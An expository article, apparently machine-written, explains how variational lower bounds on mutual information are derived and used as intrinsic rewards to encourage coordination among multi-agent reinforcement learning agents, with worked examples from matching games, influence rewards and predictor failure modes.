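# Variational lower bounds on mutual information as rewards for coordination among learning agents

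## Learning agents, rewards and mutual information

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or video game characters, learn at once in a shared environment. The best behaviour for each agent then depends on what the others do, which changes as they learn.

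The extrinsic reward, which comes from the task itself, is often a weak guide for agents that have to learn to act together, so designers sometimes add an intrinsic reward. One family of intrinsic rewards rewards an agent when its actions carry information about what another agent does. Mutual information measures this as how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. It can rarely be computed exactly in environments of any significant size, so designers train a predictor and derive from it a number that on average never exceeds the true value. The agents receive this number, called a variational lower bound, as a reward at each step.

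### Several learners in one environment

The standard model is the Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. Agent $i$ gets an observation $o_t^i$, which may show only part of the state, and draws an action $a_t^i$ from its policy $\pi^i$, a probability distribution over its possible actions given what it has observed. The state and the actions of all the agents together fix the probabilities of the next state, and they also fix the reward $r_t^i$ that each agent receives. The learning algorithm tries to raise each agent's expected return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

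$$R_t^i = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}^i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With the common choice of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

In a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, so whatever is best for one is best for all. With individual payoffs each agent has its own reward, and interests can conflict. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. An example is Cleanup, a game that Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Agents earn a point for every apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and an agent cannot harvest while it is cleaning.

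How much the agents may know about each other matters as much as which agents are rewarded. One controller could choose every agent's actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so five agents with eight actions each have 32,768. At the other extreme, each agent learns alone. Most work falls between these extremes and uses centralized training with decentralized execution, in which agents may share information while learning but act on their own observations afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. A typical version trains a critic, a network that estimates how good a joint action is given the full state, and discards it when training ends. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, says that nobody seems to have defined the idea formally,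 and counts any information that is unavailable at execution as centralized.

The arrangement suits intrinsic rewards. Measuring how one agent's action affects another's usually requires access to the other agent's policy, or at least a model of it. The agents need that access only during training, because the rewards aren't used afterwards.

### Why the task's reward is often not enough

Two agents each choose L or R, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Claus and Boutilier (1998) begin *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with this game, using different labels for the actions. If each agent sees only its own action and reward, and both explore at random, L and R each earn 5 on average. Noise will eventually give each agent a slight preference, but nothing makes the two preferences agree.

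In this small game the trouble goes away by itself. When Claus and Boutilier let agents shift gradually towards whichever action had paid better so far, pairs settled quickly on matching, about half of them on each of the two solutions. Their next game is harder. Each agent has three actions, and both agents receive the payoff in the corresponding cell, here with a penalty of −100 for one kind of mismatch:

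| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **Y** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Z** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner who explores at random, X and Z each average a reward of −30 and Y averages about 0.67, so both agents drift to Y. Neither then has a reason to switch, because X and Z earn 0 against a partner playing Y. They get 2 instead of the possible 10. Showing the agents each other's actions did not solve this. Learners that tracked the value of every joint action still weighted those values by how likely they thought each of the partner's actions was, and X has a very low expected reward against a partner exploring at random.

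Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call this a shadowed equilibrium and list it among five causes of failure. Another is exploration. If each of $n$ agents tries a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one of them does so at a given step is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With five agents and a 10% rate that is 41%, so an agent's reward often reflects another agent's random action. A third is non-stationarity: each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policies keep changing, while the usual convergence proofs assume an environment that doesn't change. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that agents learning independently may fail to converge but often perform acceptably in practice.

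Exhaustive search is impractical when agents see only part of the state. By Amato's rough count, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and five time steps has $2^{32}$ deterministic policies, about four billion, and a pair of such agents has the square of that number. Individual payoffs add another difficulty, since an agent in a social dilemma may learn successfully and still defect, because defecting increases its own reward.

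### Measuring dependence

The definitions below use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. One bit is 0.693 nats.

The entropy of a random variable $X$ is its average unpredictability:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

An agent that picks L or R with equal probability has entropy $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, one that picks L 90% of the time has 0.325, and one that always picks L has zero.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

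$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The lower bound depends on this property. The order of $p$ and $q$ matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, if $p$ = (0.9, 0.1) and $q$ = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence of $p$ from $q$ is 0.368 nats and the divergence of $q$ from $p$ is 0.511 nats. The divergence of $p$ from $q$ is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under $p$.

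Mutual information is the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the other is known. It is also the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if the variables were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Go back to the two agents choosing L or R. Suppose each picks L half the time and they match in 90% of rounds. The joint probabilities are then 0.45 for both L, 0.45 for both R, and 0.05 for each of the two mismatches. Before seeing agent 2's choice, an observer's uncertainty about agent 1 is $\ln 2$. Afterwards it is the entropy of a 90/10 split. So

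$$I(A_1;A_2) = \ln 2 - 0.325 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

The mutual information of 0.368 is a little over half of the maximum, 0.693, which a pair would reach if they always matched and chose L and R equally often. Independent agents would score zero. The measure is symmetric, and it would be 0.368 whether agent 1 copied agent 2, agent 2 copied agent 1, or both followed something else.

Pointwise mutual information is the same log ratio for a single observed pair of values:

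$$\mathrm{pmi}(x;y) = \ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

In the example, a match scores $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$ and a mismatch scores $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.609$. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.368. Mutual information is never negative, but the score for a single round can be strongly negative.

Agents act in states, so what usually matters is conditional mutual information, the dependence that remains once the state is known:

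$$I(X;Y\mid S) = H(X\mid S) - H(X\mid Y,S)$$

Conditioning on a signal that both agents observe can reduce the mutual information between their actions to zero. If a lamp shows L or R at random and two agents each follow it 94.7% of the time, with independent lapses, their actions match in 90% of rounds, as before, and the mutual information between them is again 0.368. Given the lamp, it is zero, because an observer who can see the lamp learns nothing about one agent from watching the other. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if each policy depends on the state alone, the conditional mutual information between simultaneous actions is always zero, and so is a reward for it. The reward can be positive only if something besides the state links the agents' actions.

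### Coordination, cooperation and the conjecture

Much of the literature uses "coordination" and "cooperation" loosely, and the argument over these rewards turns on the difference. Coordination is dependence between agents' actions, which is what mutual information measures. Cooperation is joint behaviour that raises the group's payoff. In the L/R game, where a match pays 10 and a mismatch 0, the two come apart easily:

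| Joint behaviour | Mutual information (nats) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each picks at random, independently | 0 | 5 |
| Each picks L half the time, and they match in 90% of rounds | 0.368 | 9 |
| Each picks L half the time, and they match in 10% of rounds | 0.368 | 1 |
| Both always pick L | 0 | 10 |

Mutual information can be as high for agents that reliably do the wrong thing together as for agents that reliably do the right thing. A pair that always plays L earns the full payoff with zero mutual information, because neither agent's action varies. Claus and Boutilier's learners ended up playing this way about half the time.

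The conjecture under test is that rewarding agents for dependence between their actions, in addition to the task's reward, still helps them cooperate. The game with the −100 penalty shows why this is plausible. If the partner picks the same letter as the agent 90% of the time during exploration, and each of the others 5% of the time, X averages 4 and Y only 1.8, so the agents drift towards a payoff of 10 instead of 2. But if the partner usually answers X with Z and Z with X, with the same probabilities, the mutual information is identical and X averages −89.5. The bonus doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of dependence, so the agents need the task's reward to steer them towards the first.

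Jaques and colleagues, who proposed a reward for influencing other agents' actions, also expected it to help because each agent's learning signal should be less noisy when agents condition on each other's actions. They wrote that influence is arguably necessary for coordination, since two agents moving an object together must respond to each other, but that one agent may also influence another without helping it. Whether the reward produces cooperation may then depend on the environment and on how heavily the designer weights it.

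The idea descends from work on single agents. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed that an agent with no particular task might seek situations in which its actions have the most effect on what it later senses. They measured this as the largest mutual information that any distribution over action sequences could produce between those actions and a later sensor reading:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

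Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it depends on the agent's situation and not on its current behaviour, whereas the multi-agent rewards mostly concern dependence under the agents' current policies. The standard exact algorithm enumerates every state. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a learned lower bound that worked directly from images, which made rewards of this kind practical for neural networks. Around 2018 researchers began to include other agents in the formula. Guckelsberger and colleagues built a video-game adversary that sought, among other things, information between its own actions and the player's next state, and found that this drive mostly made it stay near the player. Jaques and colleagues replaced the future state with the other agent's action and called the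 result a social form of empowerment. Later rewards of the same family, which Kim and colleagues review, rewarded information between one agent's current state and action and the next states of the others. The original, self-directed version is still in use. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) had each agent maximise control over its own future while treating the others' actions as interference. Two agents joined by a tendon cooperated when their strengths were similar, and otherwise one dominated the other.

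## From mutual information to a reward at each step

To score a pair of actions, a designer needs to know how likely the second agent's action was given the first agent's, and how likely it was on average. In the L/R game, a designer can find both probabilities by counting rounds. Counting stops working as environments grow, because most combinations of states and actions turn up once or never. In *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried counting on a 30 by 30 grid where two agents had to open a door for each other. Each agent's table of counts reached 100 million entries and 1.6 gigabytes. A neural network used instead of the table had 74,800 parameters and took up about 0.6 megabytes, but its estimates were noisier and the agents needed slightly more training.

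A network's probabilities are only approximate, so the designer needs to know whether the resulting estimate of mutual information can be too high or too low. Barber and Agakov (2003) showed in *Information Maximization in Noisy Channels* that replacing the true conditional probability with any model gives an estimate that is never too high on average.

### Deriving the bound

Barber and Agakov worked on noisy channels, such as the radio link between mobile phones and a base station, where a receiver has to work out what a sender transmitted. (The paper itself carries a different title from its listing, *The IM Algorithm*.) Their steps apply equally to two agents. Let $X$ be agent $i$'s action and $Y$ agent $j$'s, and leave the state out for now. The definition of mutual information is

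$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs of actions that the agents really produce. Now take any model $q(y\mid x)$ that gives a probability distribution over $y$ for each $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm changes nothing, and the logarithm then splits into a sum:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

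For any particular $x$, the average of $\ln\,[p(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)]$ is the KL divergence of the true conditional from the model. So

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative. Dropping it can only lower the right-hand side, and the average of $-\ln p(y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, which leaves

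$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence dropped in the last step. It is zero only if $q$ matches the true conditional for every $x$ that occurs. The bound holds for any $q$ whose probabilities add up to one for each $x$.

In the L/R game, where the agents match in 90% of rounds, the exact model assigns probability 0.9 to a match. The average of $\ln q$ is then −0.325, and the bound equals the true value, 0.368. A model that assigns 0.8 gives a bound of 0.331. The difference, 0.037, is the KL divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.8, 0.2). A model that has learned nothing assigns 0.5, and its bound is zero. Worse models give negative bounds, which are valid but useless.

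The bound is practical because estimating it doesn't require knowing $p(y\mid x)$. The agents act, which produces pairs $(x, y)$ from the true distribution, and the designer averages $\ln q$ over those pairs. Mohamed and Rezende relied on this in their work on empowerment. The environment generates the samples, but the algorithm never evaluates its transition probabilities.

Barber and Agakov give another argument for the bound. Suppose a receiver sees $x$ and guesses $y$ by drawing from $q$. The logarithm of its average probability of guessing correctly is at least $\mathbb{E}[\ln q(y\mid x)]$, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. In the game, a receiver with the exact model guesses correctly 82% of the time, and $\ln 0.82 = -0.198$ is above $\mathbb{E}[\ln q(y\mid x)] = -0.325$. If the entropy of $Y$ stays the same, raising the bound therefore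 also raises a lower limit on the receiver's probability of guessing correctly.

### The entropy term

Mutual information is symmetric, so the designer may predict either variable from the other, and the bound contains the entropy of whichever variable is predicted. Barber and Agakov predicted the channel's input from its output. Their inputs were data with a fixed distribution, so the entropy was a constant that they could ignore while improving the channel. Similarly, the agents in *MAVEN* (2019) share a random signal, and a model infers that signal from their joint behaviour. The entropy in the bound is then that of the signal, whose distribution doesn't depend on what the agents do.

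When two agents are both learning, the entropy is not constant, because both policies keep changing. If both always pick L, a model can predict every action with certainty and $\mathbb{E}[\ln q]$ reaches zero, its highest possible value. The entropy is also zero, and so is the mutual information. An objective without the entropy term therefore rewards agents for never varying their behaviour. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the bound to the dependence between agents' messages and their actions, and drops the entropy because it is non-negative. The paper calls the two objectives equal, but non-negativity shows only that the remaining term is still a lower bound, and maximising that term is a different problem from maximising the full bound.

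### The reward for one step

The bound is an average over pairs of actions, so each pair contributes its own share. Putting the state back in, that share is the intrinsic reward at one time step:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \ln q(a_j\mid a_i,s) - \ln p(a_j\mid s)$$

The agent receives $r^{\text{int}}$ together with the extrinsic reward, as $r = r^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}$, where the designer sets the weight $\beta$. Averaged over steps, $r^{\text{int}}$ is a lower bound on the conditional mutual information $I(A_i;A_j\mid S)$. If $q$ is exact, $r^{\text{int}}$ equals the pointwise mutual information, which in the L/R game is 0.588 for a match and −1.609 for a mismatch. An agent therefore sometimes receives a penalty even though the two agents' actions are dependent.

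The mutual-information reward depends on what the pair already does. If the pair matches in only 10% of rounds, a mismatch gets 0.588 and a match gets −1.609. The task still gives 10 for a match, so with $\beta = 1$ the combined reward is 8.39 for a match and 0.59 for a mismatch, which strongly favours matching. Once $\beta$ passes about 4.55, a mismatch gets the larger combined reward, which favours staying with the wrong convention.

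Jaques and colleagues define their influence reward as the KL divergence of agent $j$'s action distribution, given agent $i$'s action, from agent $j$'s marginal. This averages the log ratio over all the actions agent $j$ might have taken, instead of using only the one it took. The reward is therefore less noisy than the log ratio and never negative, but computing it requires agent $j$'s whole distribution, whereas the log ratio requires only the probabilities of the action taken. Jaques and colleagues also tried the log ratio and another divergence as rewards, and found that the choice made little difference.

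### Which agent gets the credit

Suppose agent $i$ picks L in 90% of rounds and R in 10%, and agent $j$ sees the choice and copies it 90% of the time. Agent $j$ then picks L in 82% of rounds. The mutual information is 0.146 nats, whichever agent the designer starts from. The credit for particular actions is another matter. Averaging the log ratio over what the other agent does gives:

| | Credit for choosing L | Credit for choosing R | Average |
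|---|---|---|---|
| Agent $i$, who chooses first | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 |
| Agent $j$, who copies | 0.066 | 0.511 | 0.146 |

Agent $i$ gets almost no reward for L, because agent $j$ was likely to pick L anyway. R changes agent $j$'s behaviour a great deal, so its reward is about fifty times as large. If agent $i$ chooses R more often, agent $j$ will too, and the reward for R shrinks. When agent $i$ chooses L and R equally often, the reward for each is 0.368. Jaques and colleagues chose a directed reward because they expected agent $i$ to learn faster from a number that depends on its own action than from one that describes the pair.

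For a single pair of actions, the exact log ratio is the same whether the model predicts $a_j$ from $a_i$ or $a_i$ from $a_j$. But the direction matters in practice because it determines which agent needs a predictor and which marginal the designer has to estimate.

In the influence direction, $q$ predicts the other agent's action from agent $i$'s own. One version of Jaques and colleagues' method gives each agent a network that predicts the others' next actions from everyone's current actions and its own view. The agent can then ask the network what would have followed from actions it did not take, and average the answers to get the marginal. Wang and colleagues reward influence over where the other agent ends up instead of over its choice of action. Their bonus is

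$$\ln\frac{p(s_j'\mid s_i,s_j,a_i,a_j)}{p(s_j'\mid s_j,a_j)}$$

where $s_j'$ is agent $j$'s next state. It is zero wherever the agents cannot affect each other's movement. In the door game it becomes positive when one agent stands on a switch and the other walks through, which is the behaviour the task requires.

The other direction turns the predictor round. Agent $j$ has a model of agent $i$, and agent $i$ earns

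$$\ln q_j(a_i\mid x_j,s) - \ln p(a_i\mid s)$$

where $x_j$ is whatever else agent $j$ has to go on, such as an earlier signal. Agent $i$ does well by taking an action that would be unusual on average in that state but that agent $j$ could nevertheless predict from $x_j$. It has to be both informative and predictable. The marginal can also be easier to obtain. When agent $i$'s policy depends on the state alone, $p(a_i\mid s)$ is that policy, and agent $i$ can evaluate it exactly.

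Some methods reward predictability but leave out the marginal term. In *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), agents that see only part of the environment earn more when their next observation is close to what their neighbours' models predict. For a Gaussian model of fixed width, $\ln q$ falls as the squared error grows, so the reward behaves much like the $\ln q$ term alone. An agent usually cannot access its neighbours' models, so it uses its own instead. Against opponents, Ma and colleagues flip the sign to reward unpredictability. This kind of reward needs to be combined with a task reward, since an agent that does nothing is easy to predict. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, raise the same problem with an earlier reward for behaving alike, which two agents could maximise by standing still.

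Fernando and colleagues reward each agent both for influencing the other and for letting the other influence it. Their two agents move along a circular track and feel a signal when they meet each other, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a set distance. They cannot tell the three apart directly. Each agent's reward is the mutual information between its recent actions and what it then senses, plus the mutual information between what it senses and its next actions, estimated from its last 20 short stretches of interaction. Without any task reward, agents trained this way came to prefer each other's company, while agents with only a curiosity reward did not.

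Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020) also add the two directions together in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They interpret the sum as rewarding each agent both for predicting the others and for being predictable to them.

### Why the bonus can stay fixed during an update

A task's reward does not depend on the agent's policy parameters, and policy-gradient algorithms rely on this. They run the current policy, treat the rewards as constants, and make well-rewarded actions more likely. The intrinsic reward seems to violate this assumption, because the marginal $p(a_j\mid s)$ averages over agent $i$'s policy and so changes when that policy changes.

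The effect cancels out. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of agent $i$'s policy $\pi_\theta$, and let agent $j$ respond with probabilities $p(a_j\mid a_i,s)$. In a single state the mutual information is

$$I(\theta) = \sum_{a_i,a_j}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s)\,p(a_j\mid a_i,s)\,\ln\frac{p(a_j\mid a_i,s)}{p_\theta(a_j\mid s)}$$

The parameters appear in two places, the policy in front and the marginal inside the logarithm. The marginal contributes the following to the gradient:

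$$-\sum_{a_j}p_\theta(a_j\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(a_j\mid s) = -\sum_{a_j}\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a_j\mid s) = -\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero. Only the policy in front is left, and since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta I = \mathbb{E}\big[r^{\text{int}}\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s)\big]$$

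This is the ordinary policy gradient with the bonus in place of the reward. The argument still holds when $q$ replaces the true conditional, because $q$ has its own parameters. The result is then the gradient of the lower bound.

In the copying example, we can hold the bonuses fixed and still get the correct gradient. With them fixed, moving probability from L to R should raise the mutual information at a rate of 1.238 − 0.025 = 1.213 nats per unit of probability. Differentiating the mutual information directly, letting the marginal change, also gives 1.213.

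Agent $i$'s actions also affect which states come up later in the episode. Wang and colleagues handle this by borrowing from the proof of the policy gradient theorem, the standard result that lets an algorithm estimate such effects from sampled episodes alone. Each action then gets credit for its own bonus and the bonuses that follow it. Their proof that the marginal drops out differentiates the policy inside the marginal but treats the probability of agent $i$'s state as fixed, although that also depends on the policy. The conclusion still holds, because the sum-to-one argument covers any way the marginal depends on the policy.

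However, the bonus is fixed for only one update. Once the policies change, the old values no longer match the new behaviour, so the algorithm has to recompute the bonus.

### Bonus in the reward or term in the loss

Instead of adding the bound to the reward, a designer can put it into the loss function, which training minimizes, and differentiate it directly. A reward measures only how well a sampled action turned out, while the gradient of a loss term also shows how to change the action to improve it, so the signal is usually less noisy. But the gradient needs a differentiable path from the predictor back to the action, which is awkward when actions are discrete. On its own, the loss term also adjusts behaviour only in the present state and does not teach the agent to seek out states where it could influence others or be predictable to them later.

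In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each agent predicts its teammates' actions, and the gradient of the prediction error updates both the predictor and the teammates' policies. One weight sets how strongly each agent is trained to predict its teammates, and another sets how strongly it is trained to be predictable.

*CoLF* (Despature, Shibata and Matsubara, 2026) uses the loss more narrowly. Two four-legged robots push an object together, and only the leader receives the goal's location. The follower has an extra output that predicts the leader's action from the follower's observations, and its training penalises prediction errors. The follower's parameters do not appear in the bound's entropy term, which is the leader's entropy, so Despature and colleagues can safely treat that term as constant. The extra loss does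 not train the leader to make its actions easier to predict. The follower's predictor and policy share a network, so any benefit has to come through their shared features.

An information term can also enter both the reward and the loss. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent, Alice, who knows the goal of a game, to reveal it to or hide it from an observer, Bob, who does not. Alice trains alone, with no model of Bob. Her bonus in each state is the KL divergence of her policy for the current goal from her average policy over all goals, and the sign of $\beta$ determines whether she learns to reveal or hide the goal. The divergence sums over every action Alice could take in the state, so the bonus is the same whichever one she picks. It can teach her to reach revealing states but not which action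 to take there. Strouse and colleagues therefore add the gradient of the divergence directly to the policy update. Kim and colleagues split the terms similarly in their 2023 algorithm. The value function includes the $\ln q$ terms of future steps, and the policy update includes the current step's term directly.

### The training loop

Most of the reward-based methods follow the same steps, whatever $q$ predicts:

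1. Initialise a policy for each agent and a predictor $q$.
2. Run the current policies for a batch of episodes, and record states, actions and extrinsic rewards.
3. Train $q$ on the recorded pairs by raising the average of $\ln q(a_j\mid a_i,s)$. The true mutual information does not depend on $q$, so any improvement on average narrows the gap.
4. Estimate the marginal, for example by averaging $q$ over the actions agent $i$ might have taken: $\sum_{a}\pi_i(a\mid s)\,q(a_j\mid a,s)$.
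5. Compute $r^{\text{int}} = \ln q(a_j\mid a_i,s) - \ln p(a_j\mid s)$ for every step, with the estimate from step 4 as the marginal.
6. Add $\beta\, r^{\text{int}}$ to the extrinsic reward, and treat the total as a fixed number.
7. Update each policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
8. Return to step 2 with the new policies. When training ends, discard $q$ and keep the policies.

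Steps 3 and 7 are a version of Barber and Agakov's IM (information maximisation) algorithm, which alternates between improving the channel with $q$ fixed and improving $q$ with the channel fixed until neither changes. With learning agents, each phase is usually a few small steps on recent data, and the policies are also trained on the task's reward, so the procedure is not guaranteed to settle.

The guarantee behind the loop also depends on the marginal. Errors in $q$ can only make the average bonus too low, but errors in the marginal can only make it too high, so a bonus that uses a separately estimated marginal may no longer be a lower bound on the mutual information.

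The designer still has to choose $\beta$. Ma and colleagues divide by the number of values in an agent's observation, and report that this works across their tasks. Jaques and colleagues searched for the best setting in each experiment and found weights from 0.146 to 4.825. They also raised the weight gradually, over tens or hundreds of millions of steps in most of their best settings.

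## The variational posterior: what it predicts, how it is trained and how it fails

The agents' bonus comes from $q$, so any error in $q$ directly affects their rewards. In its basic form, $q$ takes the state and agent $i$'s action and outputs a probability for each action that agent $j$ might take. When agents see only part of the state, $q$ needs a substitute for it. In VM3-AC (Kim et al., 2023), $q$ receives both agents' observations, which is possible only during centralized training. The target can also be something other than an action. *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs* (2025) concerns connected self-driving vehicles, and its predictor estimates the future pattern of traffic around one vehicle from a neighbour's hidden state.

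Fitting $q$ is ordinary supervised learning. The agents act, and the action that agent $j$ really took is the right answer. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters of $q$ that make the observed actions as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of $-\ln q$, the cross-entropy loss. That loss has two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a_j\mid a_i,s)\big] = H(A_j\mid A_i,S) + \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid a_i,s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid a_i,s)\big)\Big]$$

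Training can shrink the KL divergence, but no predictor can reduce the entropy, which is agent $j$'s own unpredictability. In the L/R game with 90% matches, the loss cannot fall below 0.325. In a larger game, a designer can't tell from a loss of 0.5 alone whether the predictor is poor or the partner is unpredictable.

### Discrete and continuous actions

When there are only a few possible actions, $q$ is usually a categorical distribution. The network gives each action a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities. With several teammates, the simplest design predicts each one's action separately and adds up the losses, as *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Five teammates with eight actions each then need 40 scores, while a joint distribution over their actions would need 32,768. The drawback is that $q$ treats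 the teammates' actions as independent of one another given its inputs.

For continuous actions, such as a robot's velocity, Kim and colleagues use a Gaussian with a fixed spread $\sigma$. The network supplies only the mean $\mu$, and for an action with $d$ components

$$\ln q(a_j\mid a_i,s) = -\frac{\lVert a_j-\mu(a_i,s)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The last term is a constant, so the reward for predictability becomes a penalty on the squared prediction error. The size of this penalty depends strongly on $\sigma$. An error of 1 lowers the reward by half a nat when $\sigma$ is 1 and by two nats when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

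A fixed spread also leaves a gap that training cannot close. If the partner's actions have a spread of 0.5 around their mean and $q$ has its spread fixed at 1, the bound is 0.318 nats too low per component even when the predicted mean is exactly right. If the true spread is 1 and the fixed spread is 0.5, the bound is 0.807 nats too low per component.

Letting the network learn the spread removes this gap, and Despature and colleagues do so for their pair of robots. With a learned spread, however, using $\ln q$ as a reward would keep encouraging two agents to remove the last traces of randomness from their movements, because a Gaussian's peak density grows without limit as it narrows. Despature and colleagues avoid this because their prediction loss trains only the follower.

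### What a poor fit costs

Return to the L/R game, where the agents match in 90% of rounds and the true mutual information is 0.368. Suppose $q$ has learned that they match in only 70%. Then

$$\ln 2 + 0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 = 0.693 - 0.441 = 0.252$$

The missing 0.116 is the KL divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.7, 0.3). This error weakens the signal the agents learn from, because the difference in bonus between a match and a mismatch falls from 2.197 to 0.847.

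| Match rate according to $q$ | Bonus for a match | Bonus for a mismatch | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.252 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.683 | −3.912 | 0.224 |
| 99.9% | 0.692 | −6.215 | 0.001 |

Overconfidence is more dangerous than caution. If a pair matches in 90% of rounds, a predictor that expects matches 99.9% of the time gains almost nothing on the nine rounds in ten that it gets right, and loses more than that on the tenth. A predictor can easily become overconfident when it has little data. A pair that matches 90% of the time has about a one in three chance of showing no mismatch in ten rounds. A predictor fitted closely to those ten rounds would treat a mismatch as nearly impossible and would incur an enormous penalty when one occurred.

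The guarantee that $q$ cannot overstate the mutual information on average also assumes that $q$ was not trained on the rounds it scores. If two agents choose L and R independently at random, fitting the match rate to ten rounds and computing the bonus on the same ten gives an average bonus of 0.053 nats, although the true mutual information is zero. This error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, but it can be much larger when a flexible network is trained for many passes over a small batch.

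### The model of other agents

Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of other agents (MOA) so that it could compute its own influence reward without access to the others' policies. The agent's network processes the image of its surroundings with a convolutional layer, then splits into two branches, each with its own fully connected layers and its own recurrent layer, which acts as a memory of earlier steps. One branch produces the policy. The other is the MOA, which predicts every other agent's next action from the image and the actions that all agents have just taken. It is trained with a cross-entropy loss on the actions that the other agents then take.

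The arrangement decentralizes policies and rewards, but it still assumes that each agent learns what all the others just did, including agents it cannot see.

Predicting another agent's next action is harder for the MOA than for a predictor with full information, because the MOA has to estimate both how the environment will change and what the other agent remembers. Jaques and colleagues expected its predictions to be noisy, and more so for agents out of sight, so they gave the influence reward only when the other agent was in view.

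The rule rewards agents just for being near others. The influence reward is never negative, so an agent can gain influence reward from staying near another but never lose it. The reward is also summed over every agent in view, so an agent can gain more in a crowd than beside a single neighbour. Suppose that influence averages 0.05 nats per step in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. At the weight of 2.521 that worked best there, eight steps beside one other agent would earn about as much reward as collecting an apple.

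Jaques and colleagues noticed that the reward could encourage agents to stay near each other and found this acceptable, since people also like to be near others. But in Harvest the agents do best by spreading out, so staying close may hurt their performance. Agents with the MOA did score lower there than agents whose rewards were computed from the others' true policies, though the two versions differ in other ways too. If the reward were the log ratio instead, the effect could reverse, because a poor $q$ can make the average bonus negative, and agents would then do better to stay out of each other's sight.

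The best settings from Jaques and colleagues' search suggest that the influence reward depends heavily on the predictor. For agents trained with an MOA but no influence reward, the best weight on the prediction loss was 1.3 in Cleanup and 1.7 in Harvest. With the reward, the best weights were 15.0 and 10.9.

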